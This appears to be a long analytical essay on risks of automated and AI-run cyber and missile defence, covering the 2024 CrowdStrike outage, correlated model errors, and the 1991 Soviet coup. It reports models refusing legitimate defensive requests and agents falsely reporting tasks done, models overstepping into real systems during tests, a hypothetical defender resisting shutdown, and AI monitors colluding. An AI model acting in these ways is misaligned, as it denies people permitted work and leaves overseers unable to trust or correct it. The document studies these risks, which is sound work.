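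In February 2024, a new version of the sensor added a type of rule for spotting attacks that abuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. The rule type was defined with 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for five months because every rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. One of the new rules on 19 July had a specific criterion in that field. The next time Windows notified the sensor about a named pipe, the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, followed a meaningless memory address and crashed the machine.

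CrowdStrike had several checks that might have caught the mismatch. The developers ran 12 automated test cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field, and the rule they used for a stress test matched any value. A validation program inspected each rule file before release, but it used the same faulty definition and assumed the sensor would supply 21 values. The first rules sent to customers then worked well, which must have looked like more confirmation. None of these checks tested whether the sensor actually supplied the 21st value, so passing all four was hardly better evidence than passing one.

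CrowdStrike also sent out the new rules without a staged release, in which a small group of machines gets the update first. An unsigned summary, *Post-mortem · Deploy / operator error*, gives 04:09 Greenwich time for the release and 05:27 for the corrected file. On those figures, the update disabled more than 100,000 machines a minute.

The correction could not reach a machine that had already crashed, because the machine crashed again whenever it restarted. Technicians had to start each one in safe mode, a minimal version of Windows, and delete the file by hand. Many disks were encrypted, and each of those needed its own recovery key. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about two million hours. By 29 July, ten days after the outage, about 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again.

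CrowdStrike then fixed the mismatch, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and added tests with a real criterion in every field. These changes mainly address the fault that had just occurred. The company also began releasing rules in stages, with a waiting period after each, and let customers choose when and where to install them. This should help more in the long run because it limits the damage from unforeseen faults.

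Staging leaves machines in the later groups without the new protection for longer. Suppose one update in 10,000 crashes every machine that receives it, and the company tries each update on 1 percent of its 8.5 million machines for an hour before sending it to the rest. If an hour is long enough to reveal the fault, the trial prevents an average of about 840 crashes per update. If an intrusion is as bad as a crash, waiting is worthwhile unless attackers could use that hour to break into more than 840 machines. They usually couldn't, but a fast-spreading worm might well do so, and the company would then be tempted to skip the trial on an update it had written in a hurry.

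Nobody attacked CrowdStrike that day. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that a third-party review confirmed attackers could not have exploited the bug. But an enemy who took over such an update channel could reach just as many machines.

### The mathematics of redundancy

Engineers usually protect against unreliable parts by installing spares. If *k* defences each fail independently with probability *p*, they all fail together with probability *p*^*k*. Three such defences that each fail 1 percent of the time would all fail together only one time in a million.

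The most common way to allow for shared causes is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, set out in lecture slides for reliability engineers. Let β be the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. The chance that all *k* defences fail is then about

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*k*.

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, which by assumption disables every defence. The second is the chance that every defence fails for its own reason. The table shows how often all the defences fail together when each one fails 1 percent of the time.

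| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two defences | Three defences | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30% | 1 in 328 | 1 in 333 | 1 in 333 |

If β, the share of failures with a common cause, is a tenth, three defences fail together about a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. As with extra supervisors, adding a fourth or fifth defence makes almost no difference, but halving β nearly halves the risk.

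For industrial safety equipment, a checklist in the main international standard gives a β of 0.5 to 5 percent for the computers that make the decisions and 1 to 10 percent for sensors. An older checklist gives up to 30 percent for the worst designs. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the standard's questions are ambiguous and its scores somewhat arbitrary, so these values are rough even for factories. Three cyber-defence products that shared a software library could easily have a higher β.

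Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause of failure into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the flaw, and the coupling factor is whatever exposes several components to it, such as the same software, maintenance staff or location. In CrowdStrike's case, the root cause was the missing 21st value, and the coupling factor was the delivery of one file to every machine within minutes. Releasing updates in stages weakens the coupling even when nobody knows about the flaw.

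The model overstates the risk when a shared fault spares some of the defences. CrowdStrike's update crashed Windows computers but not Macs, for example, so an organisation with both still had some working computers. The model also understates the danger from attackers, because it assumes that failures happen by chance. An enemy who finds a flaw common to all three defences can exploit it whenever they like.

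### Whether different AI models make different mistakes

The designers of an AI-run defence could have a model from one company check the decisions of a model from another, but this lowers β only if the two models tend to make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether more than 350 models make the same mistakes. In one set of results, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had been guessing. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those with different developers and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models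 make more similar mistakes. Better models will make fewer errors, but a second model used as a check may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

The pattern has continued in newer models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. By a standard formula, *k* voters with average correlation *r* are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. Adding more similar models could never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The questions were partly matters of interpretation, on which people also disagree,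 but human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters by the same measure.

Questions with definite answers produce shared errors too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2 percent of them. No method of choosing among the models' answers can get those problems right. The correlations between pairs of models predicted a shared failure rate of only 2.3 percent, so testing models two at a time can badly underestimate how often a large group fails together. But the 5.2 percent comes from 17 problems, and some of those may have been marked wrongly. Chen had already corrected an earlier grading program that misjudged some models.

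Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the case closest to one AI checking another, in which two models judge the same claims. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, both accept a false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. If two models each accept 10 percent of false claims, that drop would cut the share that both accept from 4.2 to 3.3 percent, compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent. Halving both error rates would help more, cutting the share to 2 percent even at the higher correlation. In the actual tests, mixing families reduced shared errors from 9.8 to 8.9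 percent with the same method but slightly increased them with another. All 15 models were open-weight, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest systems.

A second model's approval of a cyber-defence agent's judgement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the agent mistakes a hospital's backup program for an intruder, the second model may well make the same mistake for the same reason. Gorbett and colleagues suggest a partial test that an operator can run without knowing the correct answer. The operator asks each model whether the traffic is hostile and, separately, whether it is harmless. If a model answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong, but the test won't catch a model that is consistently wrong.

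### When voting still helps

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a missile-defence program that decides whether to launch an interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using several companies' models and three programming languages. They ran the 48 programs that passed a first screening on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed on 429 of these cases, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared faults came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had to follow.

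Voting still worked fairly well. A single program failed on an average of 387 cases, while a group of three deciding by majority failed on 131. About two thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures.

Ron and colleagues compared voting with the average program, while *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared it with the best model, which is why their results seem to conflict. In the Colombian study, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5. Voting protects an operator against picking a bad system, but it rarely beats the best one. That protection is useful in a defence because nobody can be sure beforehand which system will do best against a new attack.

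A different kind of check would probably help more than another language model. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) warns that the same family of models now writes software, defends it and tests it for flaws, so a weakness in what the models learned could get past all three, though he says nobody has yet measured this across all three roles. His remedies include mathematical proofs and conventional analysis programs, which don't depend on what a language model has learned. CrowdStrike's main fix was a check of this kind. A program that counted the input fields would have caught the error in February.

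### The outages of November 2026

Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication that a run of outages in November 2026 was linked or that criminals or other attackers had caused them. The companies found no sign of this either. The outages had looked like a single event to many people. Microsoft's email and office services went down on 11 November. Two days later, a communications failure at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. Disruptions at major banks followed on 16 November, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost its classified internal network the next day.

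AI may still have been indirectly connected to the outages. AI tools are finding software flaws quickly, and organisations are rushing to fix them before attackers get in. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report that bank executives and the NSA had given members of Congress the same explanation for the outages more generally. That report was based on three anonymous sources. Microsoft said that AI was not behind its own outage.

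The journalist Nicole Perlroth, whom McAfee quotes, wrote that people were discovering flaws at three times the previous year's pace. She added that the average time to exploit a flaw had fallen to minus seven days, meaning attacks typically begin a week before a fix is available. Former security officials said in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) that pressure to patch quickly can raise the risk of downtime.

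Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish a shock that hits several components at once, as CrowdStrike's file did, from a shared stress that makes each one more likely to fail over a period. Suppose 100 large organisations each have a serious outage once every five years on average, independently of one another. The chance of four or more outages in a given week is about 1 in 1,500. If hurried patching triples everyone's rate, the chance rises to about 1 in 33, even though no outage causes another and no two organisations install the same faulty patch.

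The evidence that this happened is suggestive at best. Clayton's statement covers one outage, and the wider claim rests on anonymous sources. People also notice clusters after the fact, so a count of similar outages over several years would be better evidence than one bad week. Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026) reports that Clayton expects more outages as companies and agencies modernise old systems. If hurried patching is the cause, buying from different suppliers will not solve the problem, because all of them are rushing their patches.

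### The case for a shared defence

Slower patching would leave known flaws open to attack, and most organisations cannot defend themselves alone. In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) argues for a "digital immune system", AI that detects and stops attacks across many sectors. He wants public support to bring it to small utilities, schools and local governments, which have few technical staff. Automated defence can already be useful. Ghanem reports that in the final of a 2025 US government contest, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 18 previously unknown ones in real software, at an average cost of about $152 a task.

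A shared defence can also protect all its users once it recognises a new attack. Suppose an attack disables ten of 1,000 hospitals an hour. A shared system that needs two hours to recognise the attack and update everyone loses 20 hospitals. If each hospital instead needs a week to work out its own protection, the attack disables all 1,000 in just over four days. If each disabled hospital loses its computers for three weeks, the shared system prevents more than 20,000 hospital-days of disruption. A faulty update that disabled all 1,000 hospitals for two days would cause 2,000. On these invented figures, the shared defence prevents more disruption than it causes if it stops at least one such attack for every ten such updates.

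That argument is strong for office computers and hospital records, which people can restore afterwards, but weaker for a missile shield. An hour-long outage does no harm if nobody attacks. But an enemy who learns of the outage, or knows how to cause one, can attack during that hour, and the defenders would not have ten days for repairs.

Defenders can get some of the benefit of a shared defence without all running the same code. Vendors of differently built products can receive the same warning about a new attack, and each can turn it into its own rules and release them on its own schedule. Some writers go further and propose entirely separate defences. Under any of these designs, operators need a way to restore the last working version without relying on the part that failed. CrowdStrike's customers had such a method, but it required a technician at almost every machine.

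## How a defensive AI can pursue the wrong goal

A defensive AI can behave exactly as its training shaped it and still do harm if the training aimed at the wrong thing. The designers may have left something important out of the goal, so the system neglects it. Safety training may have made the system so wary of dangerous-looking work that it refuses to do its job. Or a capable system may pursue its own aims against its operators' wishes. Researchers have measured neglect and refusal directly. There is much less evidence of defensive systems with their own aims, although these could do the most damage. A person can also plant a harmful goal on purpose, but that is a form of capture.

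### A goal that leaves something out

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does and strengthening whatever led to higher scores. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, used it to train cyber-defence agents in a simulator called CybORG. In each game, an attacking program tries to take over the machines on a network. The defending agent watches them, removes malware, sets up decoys and restores compromised machines to their original state. At every step its score is

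*r* = −0.1(*H* − 1) − *S* − *B* − 10*I*.

*H* is the number of ordinary machines the attacker controls, and *S* is the number of servers. *B* is 1 if the defender restores a machine and 0 otherwise. *I* is 1 if the attacker disrupts a machine's work and 0 otherwise. The best possible score is zero. The attacker's first machine does not lower the score, presumably because the attacker always starts with one.

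Restoring a machine carries a penalty of 1 because it interrupts service for a step, while leaving an attacker on a user's machine carries a penalty of only 0.1 a step. If the intrusion does not spread, restoring reduces the total penalty only when the attacker would otherwise have stayed for more than ten steps, so it never does in the last ten steps of a game. If the intrusion has a 1 in 100 chance at each step of leading to a disruption with a penalty of 10, the average penalty for waiting rises to 0.2 a step, and the threshold for restoring falls to five steps.

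That is a sensible compromise if the numbers match what the users care about. But the formula assigns the same value to every ordinary machine, whether a receptionist uses it to book appointments or a doctor uses it to read scans. The agent has no other information about which machine matters more.

Mujtaba and colleagues then tested what happens to servers left out of the defender's score. In their smallest network, which had 16 machines, they left out three servers that the attacker could still target. One checked logins, one held a database and one ran the front end, the part users see. As written, the formula also gives the defender a penalty of 1 for restoring one of them. The table compares the trained agent with one that only watched, on networks of four sizes. Larger networks had more of these omitted servers, up to twelve. The damage score combines losses of confidentiality, integrity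 (keeping data unaltered) and availability on the omitted servers, and lower is better.

| Machines | Penalty, watching only | Penalty, trained agent | Damage to omitted servers, watching only | Damage to omitted servers, trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,199 | 588 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 31 | 5,483 | 1,054 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 46 | 8,343 | 2,102 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 61 | 9,248 | 2,358 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

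Training cut the penalty by 75 to 82 percent but did not help the omitted servers. The share of steps the agent spent protecting them rounded to zero on every network. An operator who looked only at the score would have thought the agent was an excellent defender.

One possible remedy is to retrain the agent with a bonus for protecting the servers. Mujtaba and colleagues trained separate agents to protect confidentiality, integrity or availability. The next table shows how often each agent took a protective action when the bonus was large.

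| Machines | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 90% | 94% | 89% |
| 31 | 72% | 89% | 87% |
| 46 | 55% | 74% | 6% |
| 61 | 6% | 21% | 0% |

On the smallest network, with 16 machines, the bonus for availability cut the damage from 0.61 to 0.01. On the largest, with 61 machines, the damage with the bonus was 0.61, the same as on the smallest network without it. An engineer who had tested the repaired agent only on the smallest network would have had good reason to install it on the largest. The researchers lengthened the training in proportion to the network's size, so a fixed training budget does not explain the failure. They suggest that the bonus became too weak a signal as the number of possible actions grew from 178 to 673, but they did not test this.

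Their preferred remedy leaves the trained agent alone and changes how it chooses actions afterwards. A second set of rules ranks actions by how well they protect the chosen servers, and the defender picks each action with probability

(1 − α) × (probability under the trained agent) + α × (probability under the protective rules).

In the adaptive version, α is 0 until the defender sees that an attacker has hit one of the servers, and then it switches to 1. This worked at every size. The defender spent about half its steps on protective actions, and the version for availability kept the damage at 0.08. But the adaptive defender always starts a step late because it reacts only after a server has been hit.

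The operators' original goal had left out the servers. The replacement made the agent neglect nearly everything else whenever a server was in trouble, and the rest of the network suffered. On 61 machines, the adaptive agent defending availability incurred a penalty of about 17,100, more than seven times that of the original agent and nearly twice that of doing nothing. Mujtaba and colleagues attribute the high penalty to availability depending on all three kinds of server, which means there is more to protect. They call the adaptive approach balanced and practical. That is fair for confidentiality and integrity, where the penalty on the largest network stayed below half that of doing nothing, but it seems generous for availability.

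The experiment has limits. The researchers omitted the servers on purpose, so the results don't show how often real designers make such omissions. The attackers followed simple scripts, and the network had only 61 machines, about as many as a small office. The defenders were small neural networks with no information about the world except their scores, whereas a modern language model starts with general knowledge, such as the fact that a company needs its database.

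The problem also arises outside computer networks. In the firing rule for air defence, the evidence needed to justify a shot is proportional to the penalty for a false engagement. If designers reward a system only for interceptions, that penalty is zero, and the system does best by firing at everything that flies. A DNA screening system penalised only for missing pathogens would refuse every order. Engineers would catch mistakes this crude in the first test, but they would be more likely to miss something that seldom comes up in testing, such as an air ambulance that takes off without a flight plan.

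### Defenders that refuse to defend

AI companies train their language models to refuse to help with hacking. Defending computers requires much of the same knowledge as attacking them, so this training can also make the models refuse legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened with 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from someone with permission to do the work.

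The three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, together refused 12.2 percent of the requests, counting vague advice as a refusal. They were least helpful with some of the most urgent work, refusing 43.8 percent of requests about system hardening (closing the weaknesses an intruder could use), 34.3 percent of those about analysing malware and 18.9 percent of those about responding to an incident. They never refused to help read logs.

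Words such as "exploit" and "payload" raised the refusal rate from 11.2 to 30.5 percent. More surprisingly, the models refused 21.8 percent of the time when students mentioned that they were on the defending team or had authorisation, compared with 11.6 percent otherwise. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them. Alternatively, students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when asking for something risky.

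To separate the two explanations, the researchers removed the mention of authorisation from refused requests and tried them again. The refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. This supports their view, but less strongly than it seems to. If they rewrote only requests that a model had already refused, the rate could not have risen, and chance variation in the answers may explain some of the fall.

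A list of permitted words probably would not solve the problem. Campbell and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. Risky words and mentions of authorisation predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, while a numerical summary of the meaning of the whole request predicted them fairly well. The models seemed to react to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones.

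A student whose request is refused can reword it or do the work by hand, but an autonomous agent may have nobody to ask. Campbell and colleagues warn that the agent could fail silently, reporting the task complete while the system remains exposed. Suppose an agent has to analyse malware and then harden the machine it came from. At the measured refusal rates, it would avoid refusal on both steps only 37 percent of the time if the refusals are independent. If the same incidents tend to trigger both refusals, the figure could be as high as 56 percent.

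The false report does more harm than the refusal because an administrator who reads that the job is done will move on to the next problem instead of fixing the exposed server. Operators can guard against this by using ordinary software, such as a scanner, to test whether the weak point is still open, rather than relying on the agent's report.

The study did not test agents, and its models date from 2024, so its percentages are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. It also included no requests from real attackers and cannot show how many attacks the refusals prevented. Campbell and colleagues argue that attackers can use models without such training. Some can, but the best models are not freely available without it.

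The underlying difficulty will probably outlast those models, because an attacker and a defender would ask much the same question about how a piece of malware survives a restart. A company can avoid this problem by giving trusted defenders a model with fewer safeguards. Their agent will then refuse less often, but it will also have fewer restraints if its judgement is bad.

### Why a misaligned defender would be hard to stop

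Training rewards a system's behaviour but cannot directly set its goals. A system rewarded for years for keeping a network safe might come to treat its own continued operation as part of the job, since it cannot stop attacks while switched off. It could then resist people who try to shut it down, even without any hostility towards them.

Many kinds of AI system could develop unwanted aims, but a defensive AI would be unusually able to act on them. It already has the access that an intruder would have to steal, and if it runs a missile shield, it also controls weapons.

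A disloyal cyber-defence agent's hostile acts would also look like defence. Locking out an administrator would be suspicious in a payroll program, but a cyber-defence agent locks people out as part of its work. Suppose a loyal agent locks out an innocent administrator once a month by mistake, and a disloyal one does so twice a month. A lockout on any given day would then be only about twice as likely if the agent were disloyal, so someone who had put the chance of disloyalty at 1 in 1,000 should raise it only to about 1 in 500.

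People would also hesitate to switch it off during an attack, and they would often be right. Let *p* be the chance that the system is misaligned, *M* the harm it would do if it is, and *A* the harm that attackers would do if operators switched off a loyal system. Switching off is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, which means when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

Suppose *M* is 1,000. In a quiet week, the harm from an hour without the defence might be 1, so operators should switch it off if they think the chance that it is misaligned is above about 0.1 percent. During a heavy attack, the harm from the same hour might be 500, which raises the threshold to 33 percent. Evidence that would justify a shutdown in a quiet week may therefore be far too weak during an attack.

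This is a particular problem because people often rely on the defence itself to tell them that they are under attack. A false report of an attack, whether mistaken or deliberately deceptive, raises the level of suspicion needed to justify shutting the system down. Operators therefore need an independent source of information about attacks, just as missile-warning officers need data directly from the sensors. A simple backup defence would also help. If it reduced the harm done by an hour's shutdown from 500 to 50, the threshold for shutdown would fall from 33 to about 5 percent.

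### What AI systems did in 2026

No one has reported a large defensive system pursuing aims of its own. The closest evidence comes from companies and institutes that test general-purpose models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, took unwanted actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. For example, it submitted a sensitive form and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged that the cases it found did minimal harm, but it has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

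In a test with more serious results, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked a model called Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model was running without the misuse safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models.

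In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The company found that the models had acted recklessly by continuing to pursue their task even when this could do harm. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task. In a simulated version of the worst incident, two newer models still took harmful actions, but much less often.

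These incidents resemble the neglect of servers in CybORG more than the behaviour of a system with its own agenda. The models tried to finish the exercise with too little regard for everyone outside it. That is still a problem for defence, because an agent told to stop an intruder whatever the consequences might damage a bystander's network. But the models' task in these exercises was to attack, so the rates do not show how often an agent would go too far when asked to protect a network.

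Hidden aims are much harder to rule out than reckless acts, because a system that had them might behave well in every test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models it covers are very unlikely to have severe, general misalignment that the company does not know about. As the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out, the report still rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

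METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

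This is mildly reassuring about the models of mid-2026, but much less so about the defences Drexler has in mind, which would have to be far more capable to thwart anything an enemy could invent. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

### Whether AI systems can keep each other honest

Drexler replies that nobody needs to trust such a system, because nobody needs to build one. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) argues that people wrongly picture advanced AI as a single being with a will of its own. The admiring essay *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* treats this refusal to see AI in human terms as central to his thinking.

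As in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, people choose the plans and specialised agents carry them out in small steps. Drexler adds several AI models that compete to propose plans and criticise each other's proposals, and separate systems that monitor the budget, the milestones and compliance with the rules. Any of these systems might be untrustworthy, but a dishonest one would have to get its work past the competing models and monitoring systems.

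The plan fails if the systems collude, and Drexler's main argument is that designers can make collusion very difficult. He first made this argument for question-answering systems, in a 2019 report. He lists six conditions that disrupt collusion and says the first five are practical and often desirable anyway. The table applies all six to a permanent cyber-defence.

| Condition that disrupts collusion | Would a permanent cyber-defence meet it? |
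|---|---|
| Many systems would have to take part | Yes, easily |
| A single defector ruins the scheme | Only if the others cannot act without it |
| The systems have different histories and opposed objectives | Only if operators pay for real variety |
| The systems can communicate only through narrow channels | Hardly, because defenders need to share warnings fast |
| Each decision is a single move, with little chance to observe the others | No, because the same systems guard the same network for years |
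| The systems lack shared knowledge of their situation | Only in part, because responding to an attack takes a view of the whole network |

A team of models that answers separate questions could meet nearly all of these conditions. A permanent defence easily meets only one, and some of the others conflict with what makes a defence effective. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had limited communications and little information about the wider situation, and both made the mistake more likely.

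Variety is also harder to get than it was in 2019, when most AI systems were built for one purpose. Two specialised agents today may be the same general-purpose model with different instructions. Models from different companies tend to make similar errors, so they can approve the same bad plan without colluding. And models do not always treat each other as rivals. Anthropic lists protecting another model as one motive a model may have for acting against a user's instructions. The incidents of 2026 showed no coordination between agents, but this supports Drexler only weakly because each agent was working alone.

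Checking works better for plans than for urgent actions. Suppose five independent critics each have an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw, and each wrongly objects to 2 percent of good proposals. If one objection is enough to stop a proposal, the critics catch 97 percent of the bad ones but also stop almost 10 percent of the good ones. Mistaken objections to a plan for placing interceptors around a city would only delay it, but during a missile attack they could stop almost one in ten necessary interceptions. Even if people settle the rules in advance, the agents carrying them out still need the power to act before anyone has checked the particular case.

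One agent with administrator rights can also do great harm on its own. Drexler's small steps reduce this risk if operators limit what each agent can do. An agent that blocks suspicious logins does not need the power to erase disks. A second system can hold that power and require separate evidence before using it.

The CybORG agent's failure is harder for Drexler's proposal to handle. The agent was narrow, with no hidden aims and no other system to collude with, but it still left the database to the attacker because its score did not include the database. A narrow system is more likely to fail in this way than a general one, because it has less information about what people value. The critic and monitor systems in Drexler's proposal might have caught the omission, but only if one of them had enough information about the organisation to detect that servers were missing from the score. A monitor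 that tracked the same score would have reported no problem. The proposal therefore needs some systems with broad knowledge, even if it gives them no power to act.

Drexler still has a good answer to the claim that nobody can use advanced AI safely until researchers have solved alignment. Untrusted models can look for flaws in each other's designs, and an objection that people can verify is useful even if the model that raised it can't be trusted. He also calls further progress in alignment research "extraordinarily important", partly because better-aligned systems are more useful. But he says even perfect alignment would not be enough, since the people who deploy AI may be incompetent or malicious. His own arrangement has the same problem, because people choose the plans, and a defence will still carry out a bad plan even if all its parts check each other faithfully.

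## How insiders could seize an automated defence

A leader who wants to break the law usually needs many people to help. Someone has to cut the telephone lines, surround the parliament and make the arrests, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn the victims. An automated defence weakens this check, because a few people with the right access can order it to do work that once took thousands of people.

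The Soviet coup of August 1991 is a good test of the check. On 18 August, conspirators led by Vladimir Kryuchkov, head of the KGB security service, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday residence at Foros, in Crimea. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, joined them because he thought a treaty that Gorbachev was about to sign would break up the Soviet Union. On the morning of 19 August, the conspirators announced that Gorbachev was ill and that an Emergency Committee had taken power. The coup had collapsed by 21 August.

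### Who controlled the nuclear weapons

The Soviet president could authorise a nuclear launch from the "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal that a team of officers carried wherever he went. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, traces what happened to it, using evidence that the plotters' prosecutors later published.

At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August, the officers on duty at Foros lost every line except a radio telephone to a nearby government exchange. Soon after five o'clock the exchange stopped answering too. The KGB ran the president's communications and his bodyguard, so the plotters needed no technical trick to cut him off. When the watch commander reported the failure to General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, Varennikov replied that this was how it should be. Officers in Moscow heard that a rock slide had damaged the cable. Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who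 ran the briefcase system at the General Staff, heard this the next morning, after the radio had announced the Emergency Committee, and realised that the line had been cut deliberately. Later that day the General Staff ordered the briefcase back to Moscow. Its memory was erased, and its crew took it there in the president's own plane.

Yazov had a second briefcase and Mikhail Moiseev, the chief of the General Staff, had a third. Tsypkin says both men supported the coup, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) corrected a similar statement, saying that nobody had established that Moiseev was a supporter and that Gorbachev denied he was. According to Tsypkin's sources, operators in Moscow deactivated both briefcases after Gorbachev's vanished. The commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force reportedly agreed to block any nuclear orders from the plotters.

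So Gorbachev lost control of the weapons, and there is no evidence that Gennady Yanaev, the vice-president whom the plotters put in his place, ever gained it. It is less clear whether anyone could still have launched them. Boldyrev testified that the command system could not work without the president's terminal. Yuri Maslyukov, who oversaw the Soviet arms industry, said the General Staff could retaliate without the president, and Tsypkin accepts his account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms* (1991), the Soviet foreign minister said at the time that the missiles had stayed under "competent bodies", but he did not explain which bodies he meant. The US senator Sam Nunn raised the question with Gorbachev two weeks later and was not convinced, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

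### The assault that never came

The plotters also had to deal with Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, who was leading the resistance from the Russian parliament building in Moscow. Under a plan described by The Moscow Times, paratroopers would clear corridors through the crowd outside and storm the entrances. Alpha, the KGB's anti-terrorist unit, would then sweep the building room by room.

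Alpha's commander, Viktor Karpukhin, later said that his forces could have done this in less than half an hour, but only by killing many people. Alpha's officers reportedly took a poll and all agreed that the order was illegal (the Irish Times' *KGB general who refused to obey orders and arrest Yeltsin*). Yeltsin said that twenty of the unit's commanders refused one by one, despite threats of court-martial and execution (the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men Who Had the Guts to Say No*). Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroopers, claimed that he and all his deputies also refused an order to arrest Yeltsin on the first evening (The Moscow Times, 2011).

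After a coup fails, the people involved have a reason to say they opposed it. Grachev had helped to plan the state of emergency. He testified that when commanders met on 20 August to plan the assault, he thought it was a dubious idea but did not say so. Other Alpha officers said that Karpukhin had at first intended to obey.

Most of the army obeyed Yazov. Tanks drove into Moscow on his orders, and commanders balked only at using force against the crowd. Yazov had doubts too, and he halted the troops after hearing how many people were defending the building. Time's *Postmortem Anatomy of A Coup* gives several competing explanations for why the attack never came, and the evidence doesn't settle how much the refusals, the crowd and Yazov's doubts each contributed.

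The table compares what people did with what a machine that simply obeyed the Emergency Committee would have done.

| Step | What people did | What an obedient machine would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off Gorbachev's communications | Carried it out | The same |
| Move tanks into Moscow | Carried it out | The same |
| Arrest Yeltsin | Refused, by Grachev's account | Arrested him |
| Storm the parliament | Planned it, then balked | Stormed it, if the order came |
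| Give Yanaev a nuclear briefcase | Apparently never did | Activated one for him |

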